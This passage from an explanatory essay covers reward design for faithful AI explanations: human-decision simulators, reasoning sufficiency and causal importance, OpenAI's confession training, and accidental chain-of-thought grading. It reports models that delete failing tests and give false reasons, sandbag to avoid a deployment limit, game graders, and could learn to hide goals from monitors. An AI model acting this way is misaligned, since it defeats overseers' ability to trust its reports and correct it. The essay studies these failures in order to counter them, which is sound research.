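A reward can also measure an explanation's usefulness by whether people make better decisions after reading it. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the task of deciding whether a person or an AI had written a social media post, where the correct answers were known. The explanations were short lists of features to look for, with no verdict.

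The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read explanations written by three leading models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a small simulator to predict what a person would decide from a given post and explanation. It predicted 71.0% of decisions on new posts, close to an estimated ceiling of 72.9%, but only 60.8% when trained without the explanations. If *q* is the simulator's probability that a person will decide correctly, the reward is

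$$r=\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$$

Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the reward from 0.31 to 0.89, while lowering it to 0.1 reduces the reward to −1.30. An explanation that will probably mislead people therefore lowers the reward more than a good one raises it.

In a randomized experiment, 693 people then judged new posts with explanations from one of four trained policies.

| What the training rewarded | Estimated accuracy of people's decisions |
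|---|---|
| Correct decisions predicted by a simulator of people | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions predicted by a simulator of a language model's choices | 55.1% |
| A correct verdict from the policy itself | 54.6% |
| A language-model judge's preference between explanations | 51.0% |

The last row is the closest to text-only judging. The judge was given the post and two explanations and told to consider clarity, relevance and usefulness, but it wasn't told who had written the post. For posts by AI, it chose explanations that pointed to human-sounding features 83.6% of the time, but in the first set of decisions, people who read such explanations were right about AI posts only 37.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% when the explanation pointed to AI-like features.

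Real people made better decisions in the final experiment, so the policy was not merely exploiting the simulator. It may still have steered people instead of teaching them. If a post's author was "pumped but pretty nervous too", an explanation can call this a "neatly balanced" contrast, which suggests an AI, or "informal emotive language", which suggests a person. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that such wording implies a verdict. Readers who follow the hint will be right exactly when the policy is, without learning to recognize AI writing. The reward can't distinguish this kind of persuasion from understanding, but testing the same people afterward on posts without explanations would help.

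None of this shows why a model made its decision. For example, an explanation of the deleted test could give a false reason for the deletion and still help a programmer correctly decide to restore the test.

### Recovering the answer from the reasoning

In mathematics, a useful explanation should let someone else reach the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use this idea to reward the reasoning a model writes before answering. They remove the answer from the reasoning and ask a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to solve the problem twice, once with the question and reasoning and once with the reasoning alone. The reasoning scores 1 for sufficiency if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

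A second measure tests whether the model itself depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points and make the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of its original answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, the causal importance is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near zero means the model would have given much the same answer with little or none of the reasoning.

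Rewarding only correct answers did not reliably improve causal importance or sufficiency. Across 40 tasks, training Qwen2.5-3B this way lowered causal importance on 19 and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both and kept accuracy about the same.

The obvious way to cheat on sufficiency is to leak the answer. Yu and colleagues remove exact matches, but if the answer were 95, "one less than 96" would get past that filter. A policy can also restate the question in its reasoning, so that the verifier solves the problem from scratch. To check for this, the researchers removed paraphrases of the question as well, and the gains remained. A policy could cheat on causal importance by writing pages of filler, putting the answer at the end and copying it from there,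 which would make its final answer depend on the reasoning. Such reasoning would do badly on sufficiency once the answer was removed, so the two measures work better together.

Sufficient reasoning can also be wrong, because the score only requires the verifier's two answers to agree. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same reasoning on medical calculations, with explicit answers removed. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, partly because they agreed on more wrong answers. When the researchers trained a small DeepSeek model to answer correctly, its reasoning made other models agree more often (from 11% to 39%) but didn't make them more accurate (30% before and 29% after).

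Sufficiency doesn't establish faithfulness either. A verifier could work out 95 from "6 and 9 make 15, so write 5 and carry the 1", although the model never did this. Causal importance is closer to a test of faithfulness, but it applies only to text written before the answer, because an explanation that the user asks for afterward can't have caused the answer.

### Rewarding confessions

In OpenAI's confessions method, a model writes a confession after its answer, and the evidence that this works is mostly about the model reporting its faults. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to list the instructions its answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and report any uncertainties or difficult choices. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate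 and the uncertainties are covered. This score doesn't count toward the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it can be rewarded for both the answer and the confession.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where the model broke no instruction, so the failure rate among violations is higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

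The judge does not need labels for whether the model broke an instruction, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks. OpenAI does not fully specify what the judge sees. It presumably sees the main answer, because the researchers argue that a judge can easily verify a fault once the model has confessed it.

Barak and colleagues compare the chances that honesty and cheating will succeed. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns more reward on average. A false confession may also fool its judge 50% of the time, but honesty earns more if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. In the experiment behind the letter with false word counts, the same weak judge graded both answers and confessions. As the model learned to fool it, the judge became worse at detecting violations in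 the answers, but confessions of violations became nearly 100% accurate.

This is encouraging, but reasons are often harder to check than a sentence's word count. If an agent admits that it deleted a test, the judge can check whether the file is missing. But if the agent says it did so out of impatience and not because the test was out of date, the judge may have no evidence to check, and could be more likely to accept a plausible false reason than the true one.

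A test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, suggests that this gap matters. The model read in its prompt that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it appeared to confess less fully. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found that in most of them the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Confessions were also often less useful than the model's reasoning for helping a monitor detect whether a hint had influenced an answer, although OpenAI had not designed them for that.

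OpenAI describes the method as a small-scale proof of concept. Some failures to confess come from confusion, and more pressure toward honesty would not obviously fix those.

### Grading reasoning by accident

Confession training rewards disclosure, but other reward signals can unintentionally penalize it. If a judge that grades ordinary answers also sees the model's reasoning, it may lower the score when the reasoning mentions cheating. The model may then learn to stop mentioning cheating while continuing to cheat.

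In 2026, OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this problem. OpenAI found it only when it built a system to search its past training runs.

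OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had little effect. Access to the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors can detect misbehavior from the reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in that measure. In separate experiments, mostly with more affected samples than the released models had, it found no substantial change in the features of the reasoning it examined.

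Redwood Research mostly agrees, but points out that these checks could miss a rare and important effect. For example, the model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader might lower the score only in those. Since 1.5% of episodes were affected, that would be 15 episodes in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Average scores would hardly change, but in a large enough training run the model might still learn not to mention the goal. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed such statements at about 3%.

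The accident is therefore weak evidence that a little unintended grading does no obvious harm, but it doesn't show that a developer can safely make a quality score on reasoning a major part of the reward. Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not fully protect it. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's final outputs can also change its reasoning.

### What each reward needs

| Reward | Evidence needed beyond the explanation | Main cost | What it can cover |
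|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only judge | None | One or more judge calls | Any explanation, but not its faithfulness |
| Inserted factor | The model's answers with and without the factor | Extra answers for each prompt | Influences that someone can insert or remove |
| Prediction of behavior | The model's answers to related prompts | Extra answers and simulator calls | Explanations that imply what the model would do elsewhere |
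| Prediction of people's decisions | Correct decisions and many human choices | Thousands of human decisions, then a cheap simulator | Explanations that support a decision with a known answer |
| Recoverable reasoning | A verifier's answers, or the model's answers from partial reasoning | Two verifier calls, or about ten early answers | Reasoning that leads to a definite answer |
| Confession | Probably the answer and instructions, ideally also a log | An extra output and a judge call | Faults that the judge can check |

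For the deleted test, the closest equivalent to inserting a word is to return the agent to the moment before the deletion, make the test pass, and see whether the agent still deletes it. One run isn't enough because agents vary from run to run. If an agent deletes the test half of the time whether or not it passes, two runs will differ half of the time by chance. But if it deletes the test in nine of ten runs when the test fails and in one of ten when it passes, that is good evidence that the failure mattered. Twenty runs of a coding agent are expensive, but they provide evidence about the deletion, so the same runs can be used to grade every explanation in a GRPO group.

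This approach works poorly when an action has two reasons and either would have been enough. If the agent would have deleted the test either for being slow or for failing, it will still delete the test when only one of those problems is fixed. Neither reason would then appear to matter, and the reward would penalize an honest explanation that named both.

Parts of this still need a judge to interpret meaning. The judge must decide whether "the test did not fit the code as it now stands" names the failure as a cause, and whether a rerun in which the agent disables the test counts as the same action. These questions are narrower than whether an explanation is good, and people could check a sample of the verdicts fairly quickly. But the judge's errors would still affect the reward, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

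The developer also has to choose what to vary. Suppose the agent deleted the test because it was failing and because a comment in another file called it obsolete, and would have kept it if either reason had been missing. If the developer varies only the test result, an explanation that leaves out the comment will earn the full reward.
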